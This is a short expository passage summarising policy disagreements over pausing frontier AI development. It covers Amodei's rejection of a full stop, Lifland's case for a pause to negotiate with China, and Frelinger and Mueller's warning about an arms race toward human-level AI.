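Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will require many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it will probably also require an international agreement. He would pause as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations,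 and resume only if they failed and China seemed determined to race.

Belief in a permanent lead makes such an agreement harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states may race towards human-level AI because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The two researchers consider such a race a serious danger to American security, and would rather make the country's AI industry more resilient. States could start that race even if the winner's advantage turned out to last only a few months.
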